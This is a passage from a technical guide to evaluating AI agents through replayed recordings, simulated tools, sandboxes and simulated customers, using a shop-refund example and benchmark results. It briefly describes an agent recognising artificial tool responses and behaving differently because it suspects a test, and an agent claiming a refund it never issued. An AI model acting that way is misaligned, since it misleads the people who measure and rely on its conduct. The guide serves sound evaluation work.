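A call outside the recording returns an error, so an agent that finds a new route fails. Kamiński and colleagues chose this deliberately, because live tools would have let agents take any path but made scores depend on the day of the test. The choice affects long tasks most, since every call is another chance to leave the recording. If each call had a 5% chance of a miss, 90% of two-call runs would have no misses, but only 77% of five-call runs would. Some of the drop on long chains could therefore come from replay, although a drop as large as 39% to 13% probably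 has other causes too.

The validation study gives an idea of how much the scorer misses. Annotators reviewed all 750 results of the strongest model that the researchers ran on their own hardware, producing 975 verdicts:

| | Person passes it | Person fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer passes it | 488 | 26 |
| Scorer fails it | 230 | 231 |

The scorer's passes are trustworthy, since people confirmed 95% of them. Its failures are unreliable, since people would have passed half of those runs. Overall, people gave a pass in 74% of the verdicts and the scorer in 53%, and the two agreed in 73.7% of cases. The paper's summary calls the scoring reliable and cites a chance-corrected agreement of 0.76, but that number measures how well the annotators agreed with each other about the scorer.

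Kamiński and colleagues therefore present their scores as lower bounds. Some runs were wrongly marked as failures because the agent took a new route, and others because it used an equivalent tool that the checkpoints did not list. Only 15.5% of the tool checkpoints list more than one tool. People checked the results of only one model, so it is unknown whether a more generous scorer would rank the models in the same order. A model that tends to solve problems in unusual ways could be marked down more than the others.

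### Counting the misses

How a test handles misses can change an agent's score more than most improvements to the agent do. Suppose the shop replays its refund tasks 200 times with a new version of the agent, and the program stops each run at the first miss. Of the 164 runs without a miss, 131 succeed. The 36 runs stopped by a miss have no verdict.

If the tester counts the 36 runs with misses as failures, the score is 131/200, or 65.5%. If the tester drops them, it is 131/164, or 79.9%. If all 36 would have succeeded, it is (131 + 36)/200, or 83.5%. The recording therefore shows only that between 65.5% and 83.5% of these 200 runs would have succeeded.

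Dropping the misses assumes that the 36 runs would have succeeded as often as the others, and there is little reason to believe that. An agent may miss because it is confused and looks up the wrong order, or because it is unusually careful and checks its work. In the first case 79.9% is too high, and in the second it may be too low.

The problem becomes worse when the tester compares two versions, because the recording usually comes from the old one. Suppose the old version misses in only 4 of its 200 runs and succeeds in 140, so its score is between 70% and 72%. The new version looks 4.5 points worse than the old one if misses count as failures, but about 8 points better if the tester excludes them. The tester should therefore report the number of misses alongside either figure.

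The tester can determine whether each of the 36 runs succeeded by reading them, which takes perhaps an hour or two, or by repeating them in a sandbox where every call gets a real response. If 20 of them turn out to be successful, the score is 151/200, or 75.5%. The tester can also record several different successful runs of each task at the start, so that common variations already have responses. These recordings must share the same starting state, or the agent might read an order from one and a conflicting refund history from another.

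### Freezing the model and running the tool

So far the model has run live while its tools came from a recording. To test a change in the surrounding code, a developer can do the reverse, replaying the model's recorded outputs while the tools run live. Chronicle includes an incident in which a refund amount came from the order's identifier, as if the shop's agent had called `issue_refund` with an amount of $1,182. The developer adds a limit to the tool and wants to know whether it would have stopped that refund. Running the agent again probably won't help, because the model may not repeat its mistake.

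Chronicle can replay such a run in two ways. In full replay, every model call and tool call returns its recorded output. This reproduces the incident exactly and makes no new model calls, but it tests only the code that connects the steps. In the second, which Chawla and Koul call cut-point replay, the developer chooses some steps to run live. Here the first model output comes from the recording, so the request for $1,182 is the same every time. The new `issue_refund` then runs live and should reject the request. The model's closing message also has to run live, because the recorded one would confirm a refund that wasn't issued.

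Chawla and Koul built six incidents of this kind. Besides the refund, they include an invoice in the wrong currency, an email sent to too many people, a payout to a substituted account, the deletion of a production file, and an oversized stock trade. In the trade, the tool read a dollar amount as a number of shares and sold about $190,000 of stock when the request was for about $1,000. Each incident consists of a model call, a tool call and another model call. In all six, the cut-point tests failed the faulty code and passed the repaired code. A test that froze every step failed both versions, because the tool's recorded response was the unsafe one and the repaired code never ran.

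They also checked whether the tests would catch mutants, which are copies of the repaired tools with small deliberate changes, such as "greater than" replaced with "greater than or equal to". Cut-point tests caught 51 of 192 mutants, and tests with every step frozen caught none. Of the 141 that the cut-point tests missed, 110 behaved identically to the repaired tools on the recorded input. If the limit is $100, for example, a refund of $1,182 exceeds it under either comparison, and only a recording of a refund for exactly $100 would reveal the difference. The other 31 changed details that the test ignored on purpose, such as a status label. The cut-point tests thus caught 62% of the 82 mutants that changed anything on the recorded input, and none of the mutants they missed let the recorded unsafe action through.

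The zero for fully frozen tests follows from their design, so the experiment is better read as a demonstration than as a comparison. It is also small and artificial. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together, and used simple deterministic code in place of the language models. Twenty repetitions of full replay gave identical results, which shows that the mechanism works but not how it would perform with a real model in the live steps. The six incidents include no loops or retries, which make real agents hard to reproduce, and Chronicle does not yet handle parallel tool calls. A developer who runs `issue_refund` live in such a test should point it at a sandbox, because the test is meant to find out whether the tool will do something harmful.

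### Changing one response on purpose

Tool problems caused most of the failed trials in Thinkingbox, but a recording of a smooth run contains no tool failures. The tester can add them by editing the recording. AgentCheck first runs the agent with real tools and saves every response. It then runs the agent again with one response changed, for example into a timeout. Matching calls before the changed response return the same results as in the first run, so the tester can see how the agent handles the fault. After trying a fix, the tester can repeat the run with the same fault.

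Mazumder and Lia wrote or adapted 120 scenarios with 12 types of fault and tested five combinations of model and harness. DeepSeek V4 Pro did best, passing 105, and Llama 3.3 70B passed 77. The agents usually handled visible errors well and had more trouble with bad data that arrived without an error message. In one scenario, the agent has to give India's current population, and the fault replaces the 2024 figure with the 2011 census figure. The tool response includes the year, but three of the five agents presented the old number as current. Mazumder and Lia regard their findings on bad data as a hypothesis, because they wrote those scenarios themselves.

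Automatic retries raised Llama's results on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. The fault affects only one call, so the second attempt is bound to work and the gain is less impressive than it sounds. Retries did not improve results on stale data. For the shop, retrying `get_order` is harmless, but retrying `issue_refund` is risky because the refund can go through even if its confirmation never arrives. To test whether an agent checks the order before retrying the refund, as it should, the tester can replace the recorded confirmation with a timeout and add a later `get_order` response that shows the refund.

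### When to record again

A recording goes stale when it no longer represents the job, not merely when the live data changes. Order 1182 will always be nine days past delivery on the test's clock, so the task remains a fair test of whether an agent can follow a 30-day rule. But if the shop shortens its refund window to seven days, the frozen `check_policy` still returns 30. An agent that refunds the lamp then passes the test, even though the same refund would break the real shop's rules.

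Changes to the tools have a similar effect. If the developers rename an argument of `issue_refund`, agents that use the new name will find no matching recorded response for any refund, while agents that use the old name will pass the test and fail in production. The tester should record again whenever a tool's arguments, response format or underlying rules change. Chronicle detects some of these cases because its replay raises an error when the number of calls to a frozen function no longer fits the recording.

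A change in the agent can also make a recording incomplete. A new model may check the order after each refund, and the share of runs with a miss may rise from 2% to 18% even though the shop hasn't changed. Tracking that share for each task shows where the recording no longer covers the agent's calls. Kamiński and colleagues also regularly repeat the reference calls on live servers and mark tasks whose effects no longer appear. The shop could do the same for its lookups every night, and for refunds in the sandbox.

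The tester should replace a task's responses all at once. A new `get_order` response with a delivery date in May, for example, would be inconsistent with a clock set to 12 March. The tester should also recheck the answer key, since the correct refund may have changed along with the data. Scores on the old and new recordings are not comparable, so the tester keeps the old recording and runs the current version of the agent on both.

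## Simulated tools and sandboxes

If a replay stops at the first unrecorded call, the tester gets no verdict. An agent that chooses its own route needs tools that can respond to any call. The tester can build a simulated tool, which generates responses without using the real system, or let the call run in a sandbox. Simulated tools usually take less work to set up than sandboxes, but some of their responses are wrong, and the errors can be hard to notice.

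### From a cache to an imitation of the tool

In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) combined recorded and simulated responses to repair ToolBench, an older benchmark whose tasks relied on a large collection of public web services. When they retried those services, only 44.4% of calls still worked. Their replacement server first looks for a call in a cache of recorded responses. If the call isn't there, the server tries the real service. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response based on the tool's documentation and up to five examples of real calls. The server caches this response so that the next agent to make the same call gets the same response.

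This kept scores stable. When the researchers switched off half of the working tools, agents did about as well as before. But a cached response was not necessarily real. The original recordings covered less than 12% of the calls that agents made, while the final cache covered 76–97%. About 83% of its entries came from the researchers' own later experiments, in which a response could be real or simulated. In a shop, if the simulator once invented a price of $30 for the lamp, every later agent would see $30.

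In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, largely the same team (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained MirrorAPI, a small model with 7 billion parameters, to simulate tool responses. They collected about 95,000 pairs of requests and responses from some 7,400 services, including synthetic pairs that GPT-4o wrote from real examples. They kept around 10,000 failed calls so that the model would learn what a tool returns when an argument is missing or wrong. For services in its training data, MirrorAPI scored 74–86 on BLEU, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored 10–15. Its lead over GPT-4o was smaller on successful calls to services it had not seen, where it scored 36 and GPT-4o 13.

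The team also ran agents on 158 requests with the real services, with GPT-4o imitating them, and with MirrorAPI imitating them. Agents scored about the same with MirrorAPI as with the real services, and much lower with GPT-4o. A poor simulator can therefore give good agents low scores. The test covered only requests for which every service was working, so it did not measure how well MirrorAPI imitates a service that is down.

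MirrorAPI generates a tool's response from the tool's documentation and a single request. It would return a believable order for `get_order(1182)`, but it has no access to the shop's data or to earlier requests, such as a refund issued a moment before.

*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a general model but gives it better examples to work from. Its agents plan trips for groups of simulated travellers, using 10 tools and a cache of more than 250,000 recorded responses. When a call is missing from the cache, the program finds the eight recorded calls closest to it in meaning, and a language model at temperature 0 uses them as examples to write a response. The program keeps this response out of the main cache, so real and invented data don't mix as they do in StableToolBench.

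An earlier benchmark, *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), explains why similar calls are useful in travel planning. Many recorded place searches and routes differ only in details, such as asking for the top five results instead of the top ten, or starting from slightly different coordinates. Their responses therefore overlap heavily, and a model can often assemble a missing response from similar ones. This would work for searches of the shop's policy but not for order lookups, because a call for order 1183 looks very similar to one for order 1182, but its response contains no information about order 1182.

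Cheng and colleagues compared this set-up with live tools. In the table below, group utility is a points score for how well a plan satisfies the travellers' preferences.

| Model | Calls found in the cache | Group utility, simulated / live | Tool calls per task, simulated / live |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37.7% | 7.21 / 7.14 | 12.3 / 12.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.8% | 10.47 / 10.54 | 33.8 / 34.9 |
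| Qwen3.5-Flash | 62.6% | 6.97 / 6.92 | 20.3 / 20.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 61.7% | 9.66 / 9.69 | 20.0 / 19.9 |

The model had to write between a third and nearly two thirds of the responses, yet the scores hardly changed. This is good evidence for simulating lookups, with two reservations. First, the paper also lists cache hit rates for the live runs, and if those runs served cached responses too, the comparison covers only the calls that missed the cache. Second, agents use these tools to look up places, routes and prices, which doesn't change what later calls should return, so the result may not extend to tools whose calls do affect later responses.

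### Keeping the simulated shop consistent

A refund changes what later calls should return. After `issue_refund` succeeds, `get_order` has to list the refund, and a second attempt to refund the lamp should fail. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation built at PayPal that is meant to track such changes without a database. It covers shopping and account services, including refunds and disputes.

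For each task, the tester writes down the customer's goal, the facts the customer knows, the starting contents of the imaginary database, the expected final contents, and how the agent should behave. Language models then play the customer and the tools. Another model, the state tracker, maintains what the researchers call a proxy state, a structured description of what the database would now contain. The lamp refund would go like this:

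1. The proxy state starts with the tester's facts: a $40 kettle and a $25 lamp, delivered on 3 March, paid for with card A, no refunds.
2. The agent calls `issue_refund`. The model playing the tool reads the facts and the proxy state, and returns a confirmation.
3. The state tracker reads the whole trajectory so far and writes a new proxy state that includes a $25 refund. It makes this change only because the tool response shows that the refund succeeded.
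4. The agent calls `get_order` again. The model playing the tool reads the new proxy state and lists the refund.
5. At the end, a judge compares the proxy state and the agent's messages with what the tester expected.

In step 3 the tracker rereads the whole trajectory, which gives it a chance to correct earlier mistakes. If it only updated its previous description, a mistake would carry over into every later one.

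Chuang and colleagues used a second judge to look for invented information, which it found in the tool responses in 1.33% of runs and in the simulated customer's messages in 0.67%. When they replaced GPT-5 with the weaker GPT-4o as state tracker, the rate for tools rose to 3.61%. It also rose steadily as they deleted facts from the starting state, because the model filled in the missing facts itself. If the shop's tester forgets to list the customer's second card, the simulated tool may make one up.

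These rates cover only invented facts, but a proxy state can also be wrong in other ways. Three people checked 50 of the tracker's intermediate states and judged 92% of them correct. The remaining 8% is well above the 1.33% rate for invented facts.

The paper's abstract reports over 90% agreement between people and the judges. In the detailed results, two experts and the judge all agreed on whether the agent had achieved the goal in 82.7% of conversations. All three agreed on whether the tools had invented information in 94.7% of conversations, and on whether the customer had in the same share. The average of the three figures is 90.7%, which may be the source of the abstract's number. Requiring all three graders to agree is a strict test, since the two experts may have disagreed with each other. But agreement was lowest on whether the agent had achieved the goal, which is the verdict that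 decides its score.

The scores also depended on which models ran the simulation and judged the results. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced the original judge, all five agents scored between 5 and 12 points lower, and the best agent's score fell from 85.8% to 75.8%. When Gemini also ran the simulation, four of the five scored within about three points of their original results. The agents ranked in the same order each time. A shop could reasonably use such a simulation to choose between two agents, but not to predict what percentage of refunds an agent will handle correctly.

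Grading also becomes weaker, because one model infers the final state from what other models wrote. If the simulated tool approves a $65 refund for a $25 lamp, the proxy state will contain a refund that the real system might have blocked. The shop's second criterion, that nothing else in the database has changed, is a much weaker check here, because the tracker has no record of changes that the tool responses don't mention. Because agents in the PayPal benchmark send requests to the tools in plain language, the benchmark does not test whether an agent can fill in an argument such as `amount=25`.

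### How well models predict what a tool does

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately models can simulate tools, the skill that all of this relies on. It gave seven models the complete state before a tool call, the call itself and the tool's code. Each model had to write the tool's response and list every change to the state. Running the code provided the correct answers. The test covered 400 calls in 167 small software environments, such as a fund management system and a login system.

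| Changes that the call makes | Resulting state correct, range over seven models |
|---|---|
| None | 99–100% |
| 1–2 | 22–50% |
| 3–6 | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7–12 | 4–28% |

Across all calls that changed something, the models got the state right 10–23% of the time, or 19–25% with reasoning modes on. Results were similar on a larger set of 1,300 calls. The models were right in 53–81% of cases with one change, 22–39% with two and 1–6% with five.

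In calls with three or more changes, four of the models returned exactly the correct response in 50–64% of the cases where they got the state wrong. The agent would correctly read that its action had succeeded, but the simulated database would now be wrong. The error would show up only later, if at all, and could then look like the agent's fault.

Some errors were more obvious. One call added three wildlife sightings to a database, and four models rejected it for reasons not found in the tool's code. Three of them rejected a latitude of 38.75 as invalid. In another case, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to mark a task as completed because it was "already completed", although the state it was given listed the task as in progress. A simulated `issue_refund` could likewise refuse to refund the lamp by applying a rule that other shops have and this one doesn't. An agent that passed on the refusal would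 then fail the trial.

The gap between 10–23% and the 92% found at PayPal is probably due in part to very different grading. Liu and colleagues required every field to match, including timestamps from the computer's clock, which no model can work out from the code. The shop's criteria ignore timestamps, so many of these errors would do no harm there. The people at PayPal judged a much shorter description, and their sample may have included lookups, which change no data and are easy to simulate. The true error rate for a refund probably lies between the rates these two studies imply. The models tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, now have stronger successors. The pattern in the table is more useful than any single number in it, since it suggests letting a model simulate lookups and being much more careful with anything that changes data.

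### Having a model write the tool instead

Liu and colleagues asked models to predict what a program would do without running it. A model can instead write a program once and have a computer run it. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *MCP-Persona* for applications such as Slack, Instagram and the workplace suite Lark, which are tied to personal accounts that testers can't easily share or reset.

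The researchers began with test accounts on the real applications. People wrote valid calls for each tool, and a language model produced faulty variants with a missing field, a value of the wrong type, a number out of range or arguments that contradict each other. The researchers sent all the calls to the real tools and saved the responses. A language model then read the calls and responses and wrote Python code that behaves like the real tools. The code keeps its data in a file, organised as a tree in which, for example, a user has calendars and a calendar has events. If an agent creates an event, the code adds it to the file, so the next lookup finds it.

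To check the result, Wang and colleagues took 50 real calls to Lark's 14 tools, half of them successful, and compared the stand-ins' behaviour with the real outcome:

| Stand-in built from | Valid calls accepted | Faulty calls rejected | Overall match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation alone | 12 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 58% |
| Documentation and real calls | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 94% |

The documentation-only version rejected more than half of the valid calls, so documentation is a poor guide to what a tool accepts. The 94% match comes from a single application under favourable conditions. Before each call, the researchers gave the stand-in the exact data that the real tool had started with. The match also covers only whether the call succeeded, which is easier to get right than the full contents of the database afterwards.

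Even so, code has advantages over a model that generates each response. It gives the same result every time, it costs almost nothing to run, and a developer can read it and correct a wrong rule. For the shop, this approach makes most sense for systems that belong to other companies, such as a courier's tracking service, because the shop's developers already have the code of their own order system and can run it.

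### Search over a fixed set of documents

Search tools are difficult to record because agents word their queries in so many ways, and no short program can reproduce the web. A tester can instead save a fixed collection of documents and run a search engine over it. The agent can then type any query, and the same query always returns the same documents. However, an agent that looks for an unusual source missing from the collection won't find it, and may appear worse at research than it is.

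In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested research agents on six benchmarks with one shared stand-in for web search. They report that the results were consistent with live search. This supports using a stand-in to compare such agents, but each new collection still needs its own check because coverage depends on the topic.

The shop's policy is easy to save in full because it is a few pages long. In the running example, the recording held one `check_policy` response, for the topic "refunds". If the tester saves the full policy instead, the tool can return a real passage whether the agent asks about "refunds", "returns" or "wrong colour", and almost all misses disappear.

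### Whether the agent can tell

An agent may notice that a tool response is artificial and conclude that it is being tested. It might then give refunds more freely, because no money is at stake, or take more care than it would with a real customer. Either way, the score would measure how the agent behaves in tests rather than with real customers.

In *StableToolBench*, Guo and colleagues showed three people real and simulated responses from 70 tools and asked which looked more real. They could not reliably tell, and picked the simulated response somewhat more often. In a separate check of 50 simulated responses, 90% followed the tool's documentation and 6% did not. The researchers argue that a simulated weather report need not give the true temperature, only a reasonable one.

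An agent is harder to fool with simulated responses than those three people, who saw one response at a time. It reads a series of responses and can notice that the lamp costs $25 in one and $30 in the next. Simulated tools that avoid inventing details can also look unrealistic. In an example conversation from Chuang and colleagues, a search for running shoes returned "n/a" for merchant names and product links, which a real shopping service would be unlikely to leave out. The agent told the customer that these details were missing.

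Comparing the agent's behaviour with and without simulated tools is more informative than asking whether a simulated response looks real. Cheng and colleagues found that agents made almost the same number of tool calls with simulated and live travel tools, which suggests that the simulation did not disturb them much. But counting calls would miss an agent that had become more willing to break a rule. The shop's tester could run the refund task with simulated tools and in a sandbox, then compare how often the agent waits for the customer's agreement, checks the order after the refund, and refuses a late return. A difference would show that the simulation is affecting the agent, but similar results could also mean that the agent recognises both as tests.

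### Sandboxes

In a sandbox, `issue_refund` runs real code on a copy of the database, so a later `get_order` call returns the correct result without a model having to predict it. Code can also check the final database against the first two criteria exactly as written.

A sandbox takes a lot of work to build. According to figures that Chuang and colleagues cite, AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday apps, took 14 months. It has about 60,000 lines of code for the apps and their engine, another 40,000 for the benchmark, and 1,800 automated tests. The developers had to write every app from scratch. A shop has less to build, because its order system already exists and its developers may well have a test copy. The tester still has to fill that copy with suitable customers and orders, set its clock to 12 March, and make sure that it affects nothing outside the test. Emails to customers should go to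 a dummy mailbox, and refunds should go to the payment company's test mode or to a program that stands in for it.

The tester also has to reset the sandbox before every trial. With a small database, this only means restoring a saved copy. Larger sandboxes, such as a whole computer with a software project on it, take longer to copy. *TVCACHE* (2026) describes a system for agents in training that saves some sandboxes partway through a run. When a new run starts with the same calls as an earlier one and then differs, the system finds the longest sequence they share, copies the sandbox saved there, and continues in the copy, leaving the original unchanged. Saving after every call would use too many resources, so the system saves only after slow calls, such as compiling a large program, and not after quick ones, such as reading a small file.

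Testers can also use a restored sandbox when an agent leaves the recorded path during replay. If the agent does so after a refund, the tester can restore a sandbox in which the refund has happened and continue from there, whereas a live tool would contradict the recording.

A sandbox can differ from the live system it copies. It may run an older version of the software, and its data are usually tidier than real customers' records. It may also never time out, in which case the tester has to add timeouts on purpose.

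### Choosing for each tool

The options compare as follows:

| | Repeatability | Freedom of route | State | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Identical every time | Recorded calls only | Fixed at the time of recording | Low, plus new recordings when the tools change | Misses and outdated rules |
| Simulated tool, with a model writing each response | Varies, unless the tester stores the responses | Any call | A model has to keep track of it | Low to build, but each response needs a model call | Invented facts and hidden errors in the state |
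| Simulated tool, written as code | Identical after a reset | Any call the code handles | Kept in a data file | Moderate, mostly for collecting real calls and checking the code | Rules that differ from the real tool's |
| Sandbox | Nearly identical after a reset | Any call | Correct for the copied system | High, unless a test copy exists | Differences from the live system, or actions that escape |
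| Live tool | Changes with the data | Any call | Real, and often impossible to reset | Low to set up, possibly high if something goes wrong | Real harm |

A tester can choose between a sandbox and a recording for each tool separately, provided that tools which share data also share state. If `issue_refund` runs in a sandbox and `get_order` comes from a recording, the order will never show the refund. The important distinction is between tools that change data and tools that only read it. *ToolCaching* (2026), a system that saves time by reusing tool results, makes a similar distinction. It never reuses the result of a command, or any result likely to go out of date within 60 seconds.

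To test the refund agent, a shop without a test copy could write `get_order` and `issue_refund` as code that shares one data file, and check that code against real calls as Wang and colleagues did.

| | `get_order` | `check_policy` | `issue_refund` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | A recording or a reset sandbox gives the same order each time | A saved copy of the policy never changes | A reset sandbox starts each trial without a refund |
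| Freedom of route | The agent may look up the order at any point, so a recording will miss | The agent may ask about any topic, so save the full text | The agent may try a wrong item or amount, so the tool must handle those too |
| State | Must show any refund made earlier in the trial | None | Changes the order and the payment record |
| Cost | Low once the sandbox exists | Very low | The most work, because of the link to the payment company |
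| Risk with the live tool | Changing data and exposure of customers' details | Answer key goes out of date when the policy changes | Pays out real money |
| Choice | Sandbox | Fixed copy of the whole policy | Same sandbox as `get_order`, with a stand-in for the payment company |

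## Building a simulated user

When tools respond to any call, the agent can choose its own steps for handling a refund, and the customer's messages have to fit those steps. A tester can take those messages from a recorded conversation or have a language model write them during the trial.

### Recorded customers and simulated ones

The simplest method is to replay the customer's side of an old conversation. The program sends the recorded messages in their original order, whatever the agent writes. Suppose that in one recording the customer complained about the lamp's colour, the agent offered to refund $25 to the original card, and the customer wrote "Yes, please go ahead". If a new version of the agent reads the same complaint and asks whether the customer would like a refund or a replacement, the program still replies "Yes, please go ahead", which doesn't answer the question.

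The new version asked a sensible question, but the recorded reply didn't help. If it asks again, the recording may have no messages left. If it guesses and issues the refund, it fails the fourth criterion, because the customer never agreed to an amount. A careless version that offers to refund the whole order would get the same "yes", and the trajectory would show a customer agreeing to $65. Chong and colleagues point out that fixed messages stop working once the agent's replies differ from those in the reference conversation.

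The tester can avoid the mismatch by replaying only the opening of a conversation and grading the agent's next turn. In the refund example, the opening could end when the customer says yes, and the agent should then call `issue_refund` to return $25 for the lamp to the original card. This takes little compute and works well for checking one decision after every code change. But a different agent wrote the earlier turns, so the tester can't tell whether the agent being tested would have looked up the order or stated the amount. The grader also has to accept more than one good next turn, such as rereading the policy before issuing the refund.

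A simulated user reads the agent's latest message before writing its own, so it can answer a question from the agent with "a refund, please". The tester has to pay for a model call for each message the simulated user writes, and deal with the model's mistakes. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) finds all three methods among earlier benchmarks: ToolTalk sends fixed user messages, ToolDial grades the agent's next step after a recorded history, and τ-bench and ToolSandbox simulate the user.

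### What the simulated customer needs

τ²-bench (Barres et al.) divides the customer's private instructions into the reason for the call, what the customer knows, what they don't know, and how they should behave. In one retail task, the customer wants to know when an order will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, they want to cancel the air purifier in it. If the shop can't cancel a single item, they want to cancel the whole order and have the money put on a gift card. If that is impossible too, they will keep the order.

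The simulated user's goal includes what the customer will settle for, so this isn't left to the model. It also includes permission to refuse, because without it a model that tends to agree may accept whatever the agent offers.

The same customer knows their name and postcode but does not remember their email address. The retail policy lets the agent identify people by email or by name and postcode, so the missing email tests whether the agent asks for name and postcode instead. Listing unknown facts is useful because a model that hasn't been given an email address can easily make one up.

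Under a general prompt shared by all tasks, the customer waits for the agent to ask for these facts, answers in their own words, and treats anything outside the instruction as unknown. If the opening message contained every detail, an agent that asks good questions would do no better than one that never asks.

The customer also needs a way to end the conversation. In τ-bench and τ²-bench, the model playing the customer writes a stop marker, a fixed string that makes the harness close the trial. τ²-bench has two more markers, one for a transfer to another agent and one for a situation that the instruction doesn't cover, which alerts the tester to a gap in the task.

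Finally, the simulated customer should see only what a real one would see. Gholami and colleagues show their simulated user the messages but not the tool calls or responses. If the agent announces a refund that it never made, the simulated customer will accept the claim and thank the agent, and the database check will detect the missing refund.

### A customer with a phone

In τ²-bench's telecom domain, the simulated customer has 30 tools for operating a simulated phone, half for reading its state and half for changing it. In one task, the customer reports that the phone has shown "No Service" for hours. Before the trial, the program switched on airplane mode and loosened the SIM card, but the customer's instruction mentions neither.

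The agent asks about the connection, and the customer calls a tool and reports that airplane mode is on. The customer turns it off at the agent's request, but the status bar still shows no signal. The agent then asks about the SIM card, which turns out to be invalid, and suggests taking it out and putting it back. The customer does so, sees full signal and ends the conversation. The trial succeeds if the phone is connected.

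The prompt tells the customer to use a tool only when the agent requests it, to perform one action at a time, and to report the actual result. The model playing the customer doesn't have to imagine the phone or remember what it said earlier about the phone. This design also makes tasks easy to produce. Barres and colleagues combined faults from 15 groups to generate 2,285 tasks, then selected 114. For each task, a program confirmed that the listed repairs solve the problem and that the problem remains until all the repairs are done.

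Barres and colleagues have not tried this in the retail and airline domains. The shop could borrow the idea by giving its simulated customer a tool that opens the order confirmation email. When the agent asked for the order number, the customer would read it from the email.

### How often simulated customers break their instructions

Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. They called a customer's error critical if it prevented the agent from completing the task, and benign otherwise.

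| Domain | Conversations | Critical errors | Benign errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 34 (34%) |
| Retail | 50 | 6 (12%) | 14 (28%) |
| Telecom | 50 | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) |

The simulated user makes critical errors in 12% of retail conversations, so even a perfect agent could score only about 88%. The limit is much lower for pass^k, which requires the agent to succeed in all k trials of a task. If the errors were spread at random, only 60% of tasks would have four trials without a critical error.

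In 11 of the 20 retail errors, the simulated customer broke rules about the form of the conversation, which rarely did any harm. In four it left out a requirement, in three it stopped too early, and in two it invented or misstated a detail. In one of the early stops, the agent asked the customer to confirm a change to an order. The customer wrote "yes" and added the stop marker to the same message, so the harness closed the trial before the agent could make the change.

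Barres and colleagues attribute telecom's lower error rate to the phone. Telecom had 8 errors in 50 conversations against 20 in retail, which supports them, but the difference in critical errors, three against six, could easily be chance. All eight telecom errors were also the same mistake, in which the customer wrote the transfer marker before the agent had made the transfer. A harness that ignored this marker until the agent called the transfer tool would have prevented them.

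In *PIPA*, Kim, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked 50 τ-bench airline conversations with GPT-4o as the customer and found departures from the instructions in 11 (22%). That is fairly close to the rate in τ²-bench's airline domain if errors in the form of the conversation are excluded. Those account for 19 of the 47 errors there, and leaving them out lowers the rate from 47% to 28%.

Kim and colleagues describe four kinds of departures. Some customers contradicted their instructions. One, for example, was supposed to have forgotten a reservation number but began making up numbers when the agent insisted. Others left out details, such as an extra bag they were meant to request. Some failed to follow up when the agent ignored part of a request, and some misunderstood an unclear instruction. Not all of these made the trial fail. Kim and colleagues also had a judge check the conversations, but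 it missed many of the errors, so a tester still has to read some conversations.

*VitaBench* (2025), a benchmark of food delivery, shopping and travel tasks from the Meituan LongCat team, reports better results. Two annotators gave its simulated users, also played by GPT-4.1, an average of 9.48 out of 10 for keeping to the information they were given in 100 conversations, and 9.34 for keeping to a personality in another 100. Cooperative characters were the most consistent, and scattered ones were harder to control.

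An average rating can hide the errors that matter, however. If nine conversations in ten earned a 10 and the tenth a 5, the average would be 9.5. The Meituan team also examined 76 criteria that Claude Opus 4.1 had failed and attributed seven of the failures (9.2%) to the simulated user. The team relies on repeated runs to reduce the problem. Repetition evens out luck, but if the simulated user's errors mostly cause failures, the agent's average score will stay too low however many runs the tester adds.

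These counts all come from models that have since been replaced. A tester should count errors again with the model that will play the customer, since its error rate also depends on how the instructions are written.

### Checking each message before the agent sees it

ToolTurns includes a method for correcting the simulated user during the trial. In each conversation, the user starts with a vague request, such as asking when the "big game" is, and holds back details like the team and the month. After the agent answers, the user makes two follow-up requests.

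Before each message goes out, a checker looks for eleven kinds of fault, including repetition, invented facts, ignoring the agent's question and asking for something the agent has already provided. If it finds any, a fixer rewrites the message. The same model, Qwen3-32B, writes, checks and fixes the messages, so it may miss faults that it tends to produce.

Gholami and colleagues tested the method on 1,272 messages and left the rest of each conversation unchanged. The fixer rewrote 536 of the messages. A separate set of simple rules found 335 defects in the originals and 197 in the new versions, a fall of 41%. Annotators compared 120 pairs of messages without knowing which was the rewrite, and preferred the rewrite in 76 pairs (63%). The human comparison is better evidence than the defect counts because the rules overlap with the checker's criteria.

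| Fault the checker reported | Rewrite preferred |
|---|---|
| Ignored what the agent had said | 26 of 34 |
| Did not move the task forward | 34 of 45 |
| Reused an earlier sentence pattern, with no other fault | 27 of 47 |
| Too long | 5 of 19 |

Reused sentence patterns were the most common fault, but correcting them made no clear difference to the annotators. Shortening long messages seems to have made them worse, probably by removing useful details. A tester could drop both checks and keep most of the benefit, although Gholami and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't show that better messages lead to more accurate agent scores. A judge's rating of whole conversations rose only from 0.862 to 0.871.

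The checker also missed a serious error. When an agent failed to find the date of a basketball team's first home game, the simulated user claimed to have looked it up on the team's website and supplied a date and an opponent. Neither appeared anywhere else in the conversation, and the user's later requests relied on the invented game. The prompt prohibited the user from attributing made-up facts to the agent, but not from making up facts of its own. In the shop example, a simulated customer might similarly claim to have found a receipt for a $30 lamp.

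### Changing the customer and keeping the task

An agent may handle a calm, well-informed customer but fail with a confused one. The tester can check for this by keeping the task the same and varying the persona, which describes the customer's character and knowledge.

τ²-bench has an easy persona, a patient 41-year-old office administrator, and a hard one, a retired librarian of 64 who panics when asked to restart the phone. Agents did better with the easy persona. Surprisingly, with no persona at all they did about as badly as with the hard one, or worse. But each task had only one of the three settings, so the comparison is between different tasks as well as different customers.

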